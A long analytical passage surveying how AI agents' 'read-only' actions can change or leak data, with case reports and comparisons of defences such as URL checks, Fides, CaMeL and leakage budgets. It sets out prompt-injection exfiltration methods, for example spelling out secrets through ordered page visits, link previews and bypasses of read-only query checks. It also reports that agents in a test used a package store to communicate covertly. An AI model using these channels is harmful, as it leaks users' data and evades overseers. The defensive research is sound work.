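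| Kovalenko and Redchych, CAREFUL-BENCH | Irreversible actions beyond the request and repeated writes | Counts unnecessary ones as waste |
| Li | Duplicated actions and damage to other records | Ignores them |

SABENCH has a category for effects visible to outsiders, but it applies only to unauthorised writes. Agents in SABENCH also have little need to read anything, because the prompt gives them all the starting data, including emails they have no reason to open.

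In CAREFUL-BENCH, whether a function counts as a read or a write can depend on which data is compared. The researchers labeled each function by running it and comparing the simulated service's data before and after. They left four items out of the comparison, including a record of flight prices. The function that looks up a price adds to this record, and the function that books a flight uses it later. If the comparison had included the record, looking up a price would have counted as a write.

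These measures leave out disclosure, which matters because an agent can score as safer by reading more. The office and shop tests require an agent to read data before changing it, and Li's stronger models avoided many duplicates by checking first. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Llama-xLAM-2-8B had the best overall scores in CAREFUL-BENCH. In the 200 basic conversations, Sonnet took 17 irreversible actions beyond the request and Llama-xLAM took 48, but Sonnet made 459 extra reads and Llama-xLAM made 67. Nobody was watching those reads in the simulation, but on real websites each one could be logged and reveal something about the user to the site's owner.

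An agent can therefore have a low violation rate on these tests and still leak information often. In the AgentTell experiment, an agent revealed a user's occupation by opening the matching page, and none of the four scoring systems would have counted that against it.

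## Case reports of reads that wrote or leaked

In deployed products, requests that somebody had treated as harmless reads have deleted accounts, run commands and sent out private data. Some of these cases did real damage, while others were demonstrations researchers staged to warn a vendor. In most, a developer or administrator judged a request by one visible part, such as its type, first word or command name, but another part determined what it did.

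### Links that deleted things

On 4 May 2005 Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made browsing seem faster by fetching a page's links before the user clicked on them. This is harmless if the GET request sent by following an ordinary link is safe, as the HTTP standard defines the term. By the next day, users of Backpack, a personal organiser from 37signals, were reporting that their pages had disappeared. 37signals had used ordinary links for actions such as deleting a page, and the accelerator was following them. The company's president, Jason Fried, warned other developers in the post *Google Web Accelerator* (2005) that the program also ignored the "are you sure?" prompts behind such links. Gruber (2005) passed on the warning and added that the accelerator would distort sites' visitor statistics by fetching pages that nobody read.

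Hicks (2005) reports in *Google's Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that users also complained of deleted accounts. 37signals blocked the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause. Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web products, told Hicks that, as a precaution, the accelerator skipped links with a question mark in the address, because a link that performs a function such as a deletion would typically contain one. She accepted that this assumption might be wrong, in which case Google would have to redesign the program. Fried accepted that deletions should have used buttons, but said that many sites depart from the standard.

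Developers argued in the comments under Fried's post about who was to blame. Several quoted the HTTP standard and called any site that deletes things on a GET request broken. David Heinemeier Hansson replied that the wording in the standard at the time was "should not" rather than "must not", and that many developers had thought a login page justified an exception. Search engines' crawlers could not get past the login, so only people had ever followed those links. The accelerator, however, ran inside the user's browser and had access to whatever the user saw. An agent that browses with its user's login has the same access, so Heinemeier Hansson's point is more relevant today than who broke the standard.

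Some of the side effects did not involve deletion. Hicks quotes a web programmer who could not stay logged in to his email, apparently because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link. A commenter on Fried's post had built systems in which opening a record locked it for everyone else, like the file locks in Lampson's example, so a program that opened every record would lock them all. Another commenter pointed out that prefetching multiplies the load on a server even if every link is harmless. The developer Ian Bicking thought a later version of the accelerator was somewhat better because it skipped links with question marks, but he thought it unrealistic to expect owners to fix old, unmaintained sites.

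For years, anti-spam software unsubscribed people from mailing lists they had not asked to leave. An unsubscribe link in an email's header is an ordinary web address, and the software often fetches every address it finds there. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) explains that the sender has no mechanical way to tell such a fetch from a person's click. Senders responded by adding a confirmation page with a button that the software would not press. This made unsubscribing more work, and people who find it too much work report the mail as junk instead.

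Levine and Herkula's January 2017 standard moves one-click unsubscription to a POST request, which HTTP provides for submitting data. It forbids mail software from sending that request without the user's consent. Scanners can still fetch the address, because fetching it no longer unsubscribes anyone.

### A "get" permission that ran commands

A more recent case involves Kubernetes, a system for running programs in isolated containers across many machines. Monitoring tools need to read statistics from each machine, so administrators routinely gave them the read-only "get" permission. That permission covered a broad group of functions, including running commands inside containers. In early 2026, security researchers showed that the "get" permission alone was enough to run commands in any container on the machines a tool could reach (Kubernetes, 2026).

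The software had matched permissions to the type of request. Running a command requires a two-way connection, and the protocol for such connections always begins with a GET request. The software checked for the "get" permission, which fit only that opening message, and opened the connection without checking for the stronger permission that running a command should have required.

Helton, who published an account of the flaw, counted 69 affected Helm charts, ready-made packages for installing software on Kubernetes. The Kubernetes project closed the report as intended behaviour. Its developers had known about the underlying problem for years and were already working to fix it with separate permissions for statistics, logs and other kinds of data. These became a permanent part of Kubernetes in version 1.36, announced in April 2026. The old permission still works so that existing installations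 don't break. A monitoring tool becomes safer only when somebody replaces its broad permission with a narrow one.

### Queries that look like reads

Four vulnerability notices published between September 2025 and September 2026 describe MCP servers that offered agents read-only access to a database but did not fully enforce the read-only restriction.

The first report, *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* (16 September 2025), is from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of known software flaws. It covers a server whose read-only mode lacked adequate controls. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* explains that the server only checked whether a query began with SELECT, a check that misses the function calls Waghmare and Sufi warn about.

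OSV's *CVE-2026-48774*, from June 2026, describes a flaw that is harder for a user to notice. A tool with "readonly" in its name reported a successful read, but a check of the database showed that the same request had renamed a table. An agent that trusted the reply would have had no reason to mention the change. Version 3.0.9 fixed the flaw.

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published the other two notices. *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), dated 4 September, concerns a server for PostgreSQL databases that checked queries against an incomplete list of forbidden inputs. A carefully written query could modify data until version 1.1.7 fixed the flaw. *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), dated 9 September, describes a similar way past the check in a server for MySQL, which AWS fixed in version 1.0.23. AWS calls the MySQL server's read-only mode "a best-effort safeguard" and says that the effective boundary is what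 the database allows the server's account to do.

Relying on the account's permissions is sound advice. A check of the query's text has to cover every function and piece of punctuation that might turn a read into a write, while the database can block the write when the query runs. If the account cannot change anything, a mistake in the text check does much less harm. Restricting the account also settles the conflict between policy and credential that Hsu and colleagues describe.

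Even a database's own read-only setting gives only partial protection. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL rejects a list of commands that would alter the database's contents. The *SET TRANSACTION* page of the PostgreSQL 18.2 manual warns that this "does not prevent all writes to disk", so another user of the machine might still detect a trace. The setting also lasts only until the transaction ends, and an agent that can write its own queries may be able to end the transaction and then change the tables. Limiting the account's permissions is therefore still necessary.

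### Safe lists in a coding agent

Shell commands are harder to classify than database queries because one line can combine several programs, each with its own options. Claude Code's read-only checks have failed more than once. NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail* (15 August 2025) reports that the list of safe commands in versions before 1.0.4 was so broad that the agent could read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation. MITRE's *CVE-2025-66032* (3 December 2025) attributes a second flaw, in versions before 1.0.93, to errors in parsing commands and their options, which let an attacker bypass the read-only check and run arbitrary code.

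GitLab's *CVE-2025-64755* (2025) records a third flaw, which let an attacker write to any file on the machine. Automatic updates delivered all three fixes to most users. To exploit either of the first two flaws reliably, an attacker had to get text into the agent's context, so the check failed when it was most needed.

Anthropic's current documentation describes a more cautious rule for Manual mode. Claude Code asks the user about any command that matches no rule or that it cannot fully analyse, even if the user has already approved part of it. An incomplete list of permitted forms makes the agent ask too often, whereas an incomplete list of forbidden forms, as in AWS's PostgreSQL server, allows the dangerous requests it omits to run.

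In the same documentation, Anthropic advises Windows users not to enable WebDAV, because Claude Code could then trigger network requests that bypass the permission system. WebDAV makes files on a remote server look like files on the user's own disk, so reading what appears to be a local file may contact a stranger's server.

### A search that carried data out

Notion, a company that makes software for shared notes and documents, released AI agents with a web search tool in September 2025. Within a day, researchers at CodeIntegrity published a demonstration of the tool being used to send data out. Users would have had little reason to expect this, because searching sounds like retrieval.

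The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes how researchers staged an attack using a PDF they had made to look like a report on customer feedback, with instructions hidden in it. When a user uploaded the file and asked for a summary, the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, collected confidential client data and passed it to the search tool, which sent it to a server the researchers controlled. The Decoder does not report any real victims.

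The tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, and Simon Willison suggested that Notion could prevent this particular attack by removing support for addresses. An attacker could then no longer choose which server receives the data, but the search engine would still see the agent's queries, which were enough to reveal private facts in the *MosaicLeaks* experiments.

Notion announced its response on 22 September. It improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attached files, and required the user's approval before an agent opens a suspicious link or one the model wrote. Administrators can also turn off web access. Notion acknowledges on its help page that no system protects against every attack.

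Of these measures, only turning off web access removes the channel, and it also removes the search. Approval depends on people paying attention. Willison describes a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent. The experimenters replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison, reports that its automatic classifier would have blocked 89% of these actions. A web address with a customer's name in it is easier to miss than a clearly dangerous command.

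### Links that nobody clicked

Many people talk to their agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram. When a link appears in a conversation, these apps fetch the page to display a preview with its title and a picture. *Silent Egress* tested what such a preview can add to an agent's context. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* looks at what data a preview can leak from the agent.

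An attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and these lead it to put a link in its reply with private data in the address. If the app previews links, it requests the page as soon as the reply arrives, and the data appears in the attacker's server log. Otherwise, nothing leaks unless the user clicks. The agent has not called a web tool. It has only answered its user, which does not count as a side effect, so this leak would go undetected even if every tool were labeled correctly.

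PromptArmor, a security company, found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, was exposed in this way by default when used through Telegram. It recommends turning off Telegram's previews in OpenClaw's settings. The company also ran a public page where people could test combinations of agent and app. The press covered the results on 10 February 2026, and Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack* lists Claude in Slack and OpenClaw through WhatsApp among the less vulnerable combinations. PromptArmor wants messaging apps to let developers control previews for each conversation, and agent developers to use the controls that already exist.

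Willison (2024) had already described this risk in August 2024, and reported security researcher Johann Rehberger's point that software posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. Eleven months later, NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) recorded the same leak in an MCP server for Slack that Anthropic had deprecated. The main obstacle to a fix seems to be that one company makes the preview and another makes the agent, so neither developer sees the whole path.

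Willison reported in May 2026 that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak data through emails to the user's own inbox, which agents could send without approval. The emails could contain images stored on outside servers. When the user opened such an email, the mail program requested the image, and the request could carry data to an attacker.

### Shared stores

Web Accelerator had a second fault in 2005, which attracted less attention than the deletions. Google's servers kept copies of pages to deliver them faster, and some users of web forums received pages with other people's names on them. Hicks reports that Google knew of as many as five affected sites. Google used the caching instructions sent with each site's pages to decide which pages were personal, and Mayer said some sites had implemented these badly. Google stopped storing pages from those sites and planned to tell their owners what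 to correct. Mayer stressed that nobody was logged in as another person, but one visitor's read had still determined what the next visitor saw.

Agents have deliberately used a shared store to communicate. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that agents in its test environment had done so in May, through a package store meant for supplying software downloads.

### What the cases can and cannot establish

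A single case is enough to refute the claim that a type of request never changes or discloses anything. The evidence of actual harm is more mixed. Customers of 37signals lost data and mail scanners unsubscribed people, but the Notion and Kubernetes attacks were demonstrations. A vulnerability record shows that an attack was possible, and the vendor usually confirms this by fixing the vulnerability, but the record does not show that anyone carried out the attack.

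Counting such records also wouldn't show how common the problem is. Researchers choose what to examine, and they favour new and popular products, as the speed of the Notion report suggests. Vendors also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Kubernetes closed its report as intended behaviour. Google did the same in November 2025 when a researcher reported that its coding tool, Antigravity, could leak data through images. Google later listed such leaks as known issues, for which it pays no reward, so researchers have less reason to report them.

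Leaks are probably underreported compared with deletions. 37signals found its problem in a day because customers noticed their pages were gone. A customer whose data leaked through a search query still has the data and, as Lampson observed in 1973, usually has no evidence of the leak.

Estimating how often attacks succeed requires counting the failed attempts too. Anthropic commissioned such a test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios on coding agents in July 2026. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three of Anthropic's models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. But the attempts reused the same 72 scenarios, and if each scenario either always works or never does, the limit is closer to 4%. Willison found the result encouraging but asked for more independent confirmation. He also doubted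 that auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looked like a normal part of its task.

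## Which classification schemes hold up against an adversary

Several companies and research groups have built schemes that classify a request less by its name than by where it can go and what data it could carry. Some of these schemes provide guarantees that hold even if an attacker has taken over the agent. But the guarantees are narrow, and the scheme that does most to stop web requests from leaking data never contacts the live web.

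### What counts as holding up

A scheme holds up if its stated guarantee remains true while an adversary controls part of the system. The adversary might control the content an agent reads, for example by planting a prompt injection in a web page. A dishonest developer might control a tool's label. In the worst case, the adversary controls the agent itself, which then tries to leak data in any way its tools allow.

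A classification scheme can hold up against an adversary just because it guarantees little. For example, a fetch tool's read-only label is still accurate if the agent puts a password in the URL, even though the request sends the password to the server. So it is important to check which effects a guarantee doesn't cover.

Planning for a hostile agent is reasonable even though current models refuse most injected instructions, because an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models probably do much better, given the 720 failed attempts in Anthropic's July 2026 test. Even so, Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward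 secure autonomous agents* advises developers to assume that a prompt injection or a mistake by the model can make an agent do anything a user could ask of it.

### Opening only addresses that are already public

In January 2026 OpenAI published a rule for the web addresses that ChatGPT opens by itself. A program called a crawler explores the public web as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds, without access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is in the crawler's records. If it is, the page loads. Otherwise, the software either directs the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning and lets them decide.

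An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain private data from the conversation. If an agent adds a password to the end of a known address, the new address fails the check. A list of trusted sites gives weaker protection because many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on an attacker's.

The rule followed a series of leaks. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how, in 2025, a single crafted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send data from a user's inbox to an attacker's server. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* reports that after OpenAI fixed this, researchers got data out again by giving the agent a ready-made web address for each letter and digit to open in turn.

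OpenAI promises only to prevent the agent from quietly leaking a user's data "through the URL itself". It does not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, or that the agent's choice of URLs reveals nothing. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that a large website or blog probably already has at least 36 pages in the index, enough to represent every letter and digit. An injected instruction could assign a character to each page and have the agent spell out the data by visiting the pages in order. OpenAI's technical paper also acknowledges this leak.

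Each choice among 36 pages carries at most 5.2 bits by Millen's measure, so 13 visits would be enough to leak a 64-bit key. With 4,096 pages, six visits would be enough. Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. This would make the leak harder to exploit, but the order in which an agent opens 36 pages, each at most once, can still carry up to about 140 bits. In practice, requests that arrive out of order would lower that figure.

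The staged links in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* rely on the same weakness. If the crawler had already recorded every page on the attacker's site, the rule would let the agent open any of them.

Because software makes the check, a hostile agent cannot persuade its way past it, though it can still choose among known addresses. A false tool label doesn't defeat the check either, as long as the tool's requests go through it. But different parts of a product can handle requests differently. When Radware found the Deep Research leak, OpenAI already restricted the addresses of images shown to users, but Radware saw no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research opened. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the protection covered searches and page visits in Deep Research, as well as page visits in the Atlas browser. Embrace The Red warns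 that developers at OpenAI may still overlook the protection when they build something new.

The check produces extra warnings and prevents the agent from opening some pages by itself. A safe page may fail the check because it is too new for the crawler to have visited.

### Opening only addresses that somebody supplied

*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) explains that the fetch tool in Anthropic's Claude chat app could open an address only if the user had typed it or Anthropic's search tool had returned it. This rule blocks an instruction to add private data to an address, because the agent would be composing the address itself.

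The rule had an exception for links on pages the agent had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Each page on Paul's website had links for individual letters, which led to pages with more links. The agent spelled out these details by following the links, without composing any address itself. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for others to notice.

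A choice among 26 letters carries at most 4.7 bits, so a ten-letter name carries at most 47 bits. Each request looked like ordinary browsing, and the addresses did come from a page. The mistake was to accept addresses from a page the attacker controlled.

Anthropic fixed the problem by removing the exception, so the fetch tool can no longer open a link it finds on a fetched page unless the user or the search tool also supplies the address. This makes it harder for a research agent to follow a page's references, which is much of its work. According to Willison, Anthropic paid Paul no reward, saying its own staff had already found the gap.

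The narrower rule prevents a hostile agent from composing an address or following an attacker's chain of links. It doesn't stop the agent from choosing among search results or putting private facts in its search terms. Like OpenAI's rule, it doesn't depend on a tool's label, but it covers only one tool.

### Reading only stored pages

A website can't learn which page an agent chose if the agent never contacts the website. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in which browsing works this way. ChatGPT reads stored copies of pages, and no live browsing request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI can still see what the agent reads.

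Lockdown Mode greatly limits what ChatGPT can do. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis and limits the display of images. Stored pages may be out of date or missing. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting and recommends it for people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams.

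Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injections from reaching the model, so an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the setting will prevent data leaks, because enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques all leave some risk. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off every app, so the administrator has to decide which ones to allow.

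OpenAI's advice to those administrators is more careful than a read-only label. OpenAI recommends against enabling either read or write actions in apps they don't trust. For trusted apps, it considers reads less likely than writes to leak data, but warns that reads can bring in sensitive data for an attacker to steal. It advises enabling a write only if nobody malicious can see its effect. The classification then depends on who can see the effect, which the administrator has to work out.

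Lockdown Mode's guarantee about browsing should hold against hostile content or a hostile agent, because the agent has no live connection to misuse. A falsely labelled app could still get data out if an administrator enabled it. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes the design because it doesn't rely on another AI system that an attacker could fool. He also infers from the setting's existence that ChatGPT's defaults don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

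### The lethal trifecta

Address rules apply to one request at a time, but a leak usually depends on what else the agent has read. An outside attacker needs all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Two honestly labelled read-only tools can supply all three. Willison argues that the third is by far the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

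Waghmare and Sufi's session guard is a rule of this type, and it flagged all 29 attack actions in their replay, compared with 18 for the rule that distinguished only reads from writes. Someone must correctly identify every tool that can send data out, because a false label can defeat the guard. The trifecta also assumes that the danger comes from outside the agent. A hostile agent needs no instructions from a web page, so it can leak private data if it has access to the data and a way to send it out. The session guard also covers this case because it reacts to any data the session has read, but only if the user refuses the request.

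### Tracking where data came from

Under a session rule, everything after a risky read is suspect. Information-flow control, the approach behind Fides, is more precise because it tracks labels on each piece of data as the agent works. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another. Only Bob and Carol may then read a summary of both, and the summary is trusted only if both documents were trusted.

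Costa and colleagues use these labels in Fides to enforce two basic rules. An agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the decision. It may send data only to people allowed to read it. Fides's main contribution is to let the agent do useful work with untrusted text under these rules.

For example, a user asks an agent to check three emails and add any requested meeting to the calendar. Fides stores the text of the emails where the main model can't read it. A separate model with no tools reads the emails and answers only yes or no when asked whether they contain a meeting request. If the answer is yes, that model extracts the details, and the main model passes them to the calendar tool without seeing them. An attacker who wrote one of the emails can influence the main model's plan only through the yes-or-no answer, which carries at most one bit, but can still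 supply a false date or time.

Fides has no single class for harmless tools. In the tests, an agent could usually read without restriction, but what it had read limited what it could do next. The rules covered 27 tools, most of which send, create, change or delete something. None covered reading emails or opening a web page. The rules did block outgoing messages that contained a link from an untrusted source, because opening the link could leak data.

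Without these rules, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o carried out 152 injected tasks. With the rules it carried out none, and Fides also carried out none. The two differed in how much other work they could do. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, using o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
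| Ordinary agent, with rules | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| Fides, with rules | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four settings, Fides's task completion rate was about 16 percentage points higher than that of the ordinary agent with the same rules, but 23 points lower than that of the unprotected agent. Many of its failures were intended. For instance, some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. The gap with the unprotected agent would probably be smaller with newer models, since replacing GPT-4o with o1 raised Fides's average from 50% to 61%.

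Fides assumes that the model and the tools' descriptions are trustworthy, so its guarantees don't cover a hostile agent or a false label. It also treats the user's messages as public, so it doesn't protect confidential questions that a research agent may reveal. For most tools that send messages, the tests required only one of the two basic rules to hold. If no untrusted text had influenced the agent, it could send confidential data to someone not allowed to read it, because the researchers treated this as the user's intention. An agent that was hostile from the start could get past this looser version. A stricter version requires both rules.

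Costa and colleagues concede that an observer can still learn something from the order of an agent's tool calls, and that their model does not cover timing or packet sizes. They consider full noninterference too restrictive because it would essentially forbid an agent from using any tool with a publicly visible effect after using any tool that might read a secret.

Microsoft added an experimental version of Fides to its agent software in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that reads public bug reports. If a malicious report tells the agent to read a file of passwords and post the contents in a public comment, the agent may read the file, but the software then blocks the comment. The read is harmless as long as the agent cannot pass on what it learns.

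This depends on developers labelling every data source. Microsoft says the software treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, the least restrictive combination, and has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. The Model Context Protocol's defaults are more cautious.

Another approach is to have a model inspect what the agent is about to send. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tests a system that does this. The checks increased the time per run by 37%, and rewording the sensitive data could get it past the checker. A label that follows data through the system doesn't have this weakness, because it stays the same when the wording changes.

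### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, makes a plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. One model receives only this request and turns it into a short program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. Software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

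Keeping the two models apart stops the email from changing the plan, but an attacker could still supply a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore checks where the address came from before sending anything. In Willison's example, the tool that gets the email may always run, but the tool that sends the reminder may run only if the recipient is trusted. Otherwise, the software can ask the user. Always allowing a web fetch would be riskier, because the URL could contain private data from an earlier step.

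Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and that no injection succeeded within its threat model. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss of usefulness comparatively modest, but *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

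The loss can also be much larger. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its usefulness on the banking tasks. Banking is probably a hard case. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks, as ones where the right action depends on what the agent reads. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions.

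CaMeL's developers demonstrated side channels in their own system. Garby and colleagues describe two further gaps in its tracking. The first is that a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, which CaMeL misses because it tracks only the steps that run. The second is in the ordinary software around CaMeL, which tries again after a blocked attempt. Whether CaMeL blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and enough attempts can reveal the whole secret.

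Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents without these gaps and proved, with the proof checked in the proof assistant Lean, that every program in it satisfies a form of noninterference. A program can still leak information through whether it finishes, and developers can relax the rules at marked points. On the banking tasks, an agent in this language was about as useful as CaMeL with its checks off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. This suggests that, at least on these tasks, a strong guarantee need not reduce usefulness as much as CaMeL's checks did.

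### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most of these results come from tests on fixed collections of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that such tests once made filters and specially trained models look strong. Other researchers then designed attacks against twelve such defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

Rules that software enforces may be harder to beat, because an attacker has to find a harmful action that the rules permit. Narisetty and colleagues tested this on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, so knowing about the defence didn't help the attacker. But the test used one small model and one handwritten attack, and the researchers say a stronger, automatically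 optimised attack might do better.

*The Framing Gap* (2026) compares two approaches on a small model. Reworded attacks succeeded 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and never against CaMeL-style isolation. Under isolation, however, the model reading the attacker's page never had the secret, so it could not leak it. The planning model did have access to the secret and leaked it once in 100 trials, which is a more useful measure of isolation.

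### Limiting how much can leave

If some leakage is unavoidable, a scheme can try to keep it small. Zhao and colleagues take this approach in AgenticOS, assuming that an attacker may control the agent completely. Before a task starts, somebody has to declare what the agent needs, including which websites it may contact, what types of request it may make, and how often. The system then builds an environment with only those functions. If the declaration doesn't mention the network, the agent has no network function to call.

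In AgenticOS, a tool that falsely claims to need no write access doesn't get any, whereas a client that trusts a read-only label gives a dishonest tool more freedom. This protection depends on an honest approval process and on the software that builds the environment. Zhao and colleagues warn that an undocumented function in a shared library could open a back door.

For requests that do go out, they propose several restrictions:

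- Fixed formats replace free text with approved fields or templates, which leaves less room for hidden data.
- Batching collects requests and sends them at set times, so the exact moment when the agent made each one no longer shows.
- Padding adds random data to fill each message to a standard size.
- Rate limits and budgets restrict how many messages the agent can send.

An invented example shows what these restrictions can achieve together. Suppose the software sends at most one request per minute, chosen from k fixed forms, and pads them all to the same size. The agent can pick one of the forms or send nothing, so over n minutes it can leak at most

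n · log₂(k + 1) bits

If an agent can send one of 15 request forms each minute, or send nothing, it has 16 choices and can leak 4 bits per minute, enough to leak a 64-bit key in 16 minutes. With only one form, the agent can still choose whether to send it, which leaks up to 60 bits in an hour. Leakage would fall to zero only if the software sent the same requests at the same times regardless of the agent's choices. Fetching a fixed set of pages partly does this.

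Zhao and colleagues say that covert channels "cannot be completely eliminated". An agent can still encode information by choosing whether to make a call or which of several acceptable summaries to write. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) likewise proposes a leakage budget for each destination, since an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

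AgenticOS is a conceptual design, so its security benefits are expected but have not been measured. The extra checks and fixed sending times would slow agents down. Existing software would need changes to run inside it, and the fixed forms would not suit a research agent that needs to search freely.

### Comparing the schemes

Plain labels require the least work of any scheme, almost none for a tool's developer, and they reduce the number of prompts. However, they hold up against a dishonest developer only if something else enforces them, such as a database account without write permission.

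Reversibility classes help a user recover from mistakes, but they require keeping backups and checking that the backups work. Zhao and colleagues would let agents take low-risk, reversible actions automatically and require a person's approval for irreversible ones. An adversary can undermine this by changing a file after the agent does, so that nobody can safely restore the old copy.

Impact penalties offer little protection against an attacker who has taken control of the agent, and a strong penalty can make the agent less useful. They were meant to prevent accidents an agent causes while pursuing its own task, which the other schemes mostly don't address.

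In the table, "holds" means that the scheme keeps its own promise, however narrow.

| Scheme | Promise | Hostile content | False tool label | Hostile agent | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain read-only labels | The tool does not modify its environment | Holds if the label is accurate | Fails unless something enforces the label | Holds if the label is accurate | Anything the agent writes in a request |
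| Reversibility classes | Somebody can undo the action | Partly: later changes can defeat the undo | Fails if the class relies on the label | Partly, for the same reason | Everything an observer has learned |
| Impact penalties | The agent has a reason to avoid unnecessary change | Only while training still guides the agent | Depends on the agent's model of the tool | Fails | Effects missing from the designer's description |
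| Public addresses only | No private data in an automatically opened address | Holds | Holds for requests that go through the check | Holds | Choice among known addresses |
| Supplied addresses only | The agent opens no address it composed | Holds since the July 2026 fix | Holds for this one tool | Holds | Search terms and choice among results |
| Stored pages only | Browsing sends no live request | Holds | Holds for browsing; enabled apps can leak | Holds for browsing | Enabled apps, wrong answers |
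| Session guard | The user must approve risky ways out after a read | Held in a replay of 29 attack actions | Fails if a label hides a way out | Holds if the tool list is complete | Approved destinations, careless approval |
| Fides and CaMeL | Data flows only where the policies allow | Held in most tests; CaMeL's tracking has gaps | Fails if data has the wrong label | Partly: Fides assumes a trustworthy model | Choice and order of calls, timing |
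| Limits on outgoing traffic | Leakage stays below a set rate | Should hold, but untested | Should hold if the approval process is honest | Should hold, but untested | A small leak in every session |
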